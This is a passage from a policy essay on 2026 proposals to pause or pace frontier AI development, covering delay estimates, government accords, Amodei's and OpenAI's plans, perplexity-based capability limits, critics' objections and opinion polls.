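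The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In a simplified version, suppose the old model lets a company do research at speed $s_1$ and the new one at speed $s_2$. A wait of $w$ days then delays the company by

$$w\left(1-\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

days. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, a 60-day wait costs 20 days. The wait matters most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when people have most reason to want it.

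Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates for the AI Futures Project:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The same group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

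These two analyses aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's work. Lifland also wants a much longer halt. The exact numbers depend on contested guesses about how fast AI can speed up its own development. The explanation for the small effect is more convincing, because it requires only that companies have a good older model to fall back on.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 60-day wait provides about a third of a year. The staff transfer in Anthropic's November announcement may be more useful than the wait, because it could improve safety even if the delay is tiny.

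### Laws, agreements and speeches

Some governments have passed binding rules on frontier AI, but these mostly concern what companies disclose and the products they release. A California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and can fine it for refusing. Neither law limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model.

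US export controls on China are the binding measure that comes closest to slowing AI development. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has since allowed some. US administrations have thus been more willing to slow Chinese companies than American ones.

The main American agreement of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Basu, the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though its text mentions possible future laws. Amodei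 signed it but called it only "a start".

The Accord covers supervision and doesn't require anyone to slow down. Days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. But Condon reports that he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The two governments are also setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. Countries that wanted a pause would need some such channel, although a hotline can't stop a training run.

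On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. None of these is a limit on the speed of development. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law dedicated to AI, so for now the compact is a diplomatic aim.

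### From an option to pause to a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic came out in favour of "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this statement, but the blogger thought it convenient for a company earning billions to suggest a pause during which its income would continue. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted a global mechanism loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, and that it thought all the leading laboratories would have to take part.

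In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed the letter. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, pacing means limiting a future acceleration, and someone could sign the letter while opposing any reduction in the current speed.

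Amodei proposed a more definite plan in September, with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreement among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with countries such as China. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that some agreements among companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. In the United States, for example, competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

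In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model's safety measures had not kept up with its capabilities. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait.

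It isn't clear for whom a pause would be "infeasible". Anthropic can delay its own training, and Amodei added that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The law he wants would also give the American government the power to block any company in the country from training, which is most of what a national pause would require. His claim is therefore plausible only for a worldwide pause, because, as he says, it is hard to check that authoritarian states comply. He also thinks a pause is undesirable, for reasons that include the benefits of AI and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first, but those reasons need a separate defence.

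On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had called for a more drastic measure at a conference in New York that month. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that he wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The six questions that define a pause show how far apart these proposals are:

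| Question | Employees' letter | Amodei | OpenAI | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Automated AI development | Using a much stronger model to improve the next; training or deploying models with inadequate safety measures | Building AI that exceeds human ability by more than an agreed amount | The biggest training runs |
| Which actors? | Developers in several countries | Companies at or near the frontier | AI companies that join the agreement | Companies training the largest models |
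| For how long? | Not stated | 60 to 90 days per model at first; no fixed length for a blocked model | No fixed length | Indefinitely |
| What triggers it? | Not stated | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | Reaching a limit | Nothing further |
| What ends it? | Not stated | The passing of time, or better safety measures | Adequate safeguards | Not stated |
| What continues? | AI development at a deliberate pace | Safety work, and research with older models | Development below the limit | Narrow models, sale of existing ones, and safety work |

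Under the definitions of halting and pacing, Amodei's waiting period paces the whole field through a series of short pauses in one activity. His capability thresholds and OpenAI's limits could produce longer halts, because a company that never found adequate safeguards could never continue. Altman and Brockman accept this possibility, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. As with the 2025 Statement, someone would have to decide what counts as adequate.

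### How to measure a limit

OpenAI's suggested yardstick, from its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads $N$ words and gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes in position $i$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

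Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that changes gradually as models improve. An exam score stops being informative once models answer every question correctly, but models can usually still get a little better at predicting text.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could still make its model more capable by training it to write software or run experiments instead of improving its predictions. A fixed limit on training compute has a similar weakness, because developers learn to do more with the permitted amount.

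Kaplan works for a competitor, but readers don't need to trust him to accept his objection, since companies already use reinforcement learning to improve models after pretraining. The proposal still has some use, because regulators could combine perplexity with tests of particular skills, though this would lead to more arguments about which tests to use.

### Those who want a full stop

Critics who fear a loss of control think these proposals are far too weak. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Olle Häggström complains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that slowing to 50 km/h wouldn't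 help because the driver needs to stop. He now thinks Amodei's offer is closer to slowing to 85 km/h. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that driving slowly won't reveal it, which Amodei disputes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to adopt the treaty it drafted in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building new data centres, which would limit the supply of computing power but leave companies free to train models in existing ones.

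Hendrycks says he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" is now necessary. He would make exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, companies could make their existing models more reliable and help secure critical infrastructure.

Lifland proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough. This plan gives more weight to the fear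 of China than a simple call to stop does. But it would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate, and once work had stopped, the government would be under great pressure to declare the talks a failure.

### Self-interest, surveillance and China

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was seeking rules that would favour it over competitors. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and has a large safety staff, so it could comply more easily than a new rival. Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period most disadvantages whoever has the strongest model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass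 stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

The September plan also drew criticism from people who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The February 2026 decision supports that prediction. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic can be independent. If the company's investors pay them well, they have a reason to please the company, and if they earn much less than its staff, they will soon apply for jobs there. Supervisors in banks are effective because governments require them and can impose large fines.

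Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, because they include mandatory testing and a government power to block models. But Karpf's point holds until a legislature passes such a law, because Anthropic can end its own arrangements at any time.

Others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, ask what a pause is for. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. His answer applies only to technical research. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to set up regulators and write liability laws, which governments could have done without better models to study.

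Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected at the New York conference that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for a pause of a few years on the biggest training runs, because inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and chip factories. The objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, which would have to cover research too.

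Some executives reject a coordinated slowdown for other reasons. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has pushed back against the idea, and that some technology leaders bristle at the suggestion that they can't ensure safety by themselves. Altman supports pacing but concedes that safety measures have "significant costs". If one large developer refuses to take part, it could catch up while the others hold back.

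In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed using technological monopolies and exclusive groups to hold others back. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the chip controls. Chinese officials could see a slowdown on those terms as an agreement to stay behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the American plan for atomic energy in the 1940s. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but that would give up the advantage Amodei wants to protect.

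### Would a halt last for ever?

Katja Grace argues that a halt to AI development is unlikely to become permanent, though opponents of a pause often fear that it would. The halts that have lasted longest, such as the one on human cloning, mostly concern things that few people want to buy, which supports her view. Advanced AI would be worth a great deal to companies, armies and patients, who would keep asking governments to lift the restrictions. Enforcement would also become harder as algorithms improved.

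Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy became permanent even though people want to buy electricity. But Germany could import power from its neighbours, while a country that gave up advanced AI under a worldwide halt could not import it from anyone, so the pressure to resume would probably be greater. A halt could still last much longer than its supporters intended, and for someone waiting for a treatment, a thirty-year delay may be as bad as a permanent one.

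### What the polls measure

Most Americans tell pollsters that they are uneasy about the speed of AI development:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% said it should wait |

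The AP-NORC result includes majorities of both main parties. But people who think AI is developing too fast can still oppose a halt, and those who worry about extinction can think that racing China is the safest response. Only the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, came close to asking about one. None of the three results shows what people would give up for a slower pace, such as cheaper services or an American lead.

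Hendrycks thinks that the November 2026 midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel, and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly. If he is right, public opinion has made American legislation more feasible. Public support doesn't show that slowing down is feasible, though, because American voters can't make the Chinese government accept inspections, and their opinions don't help an inspector find a hidden data centre.
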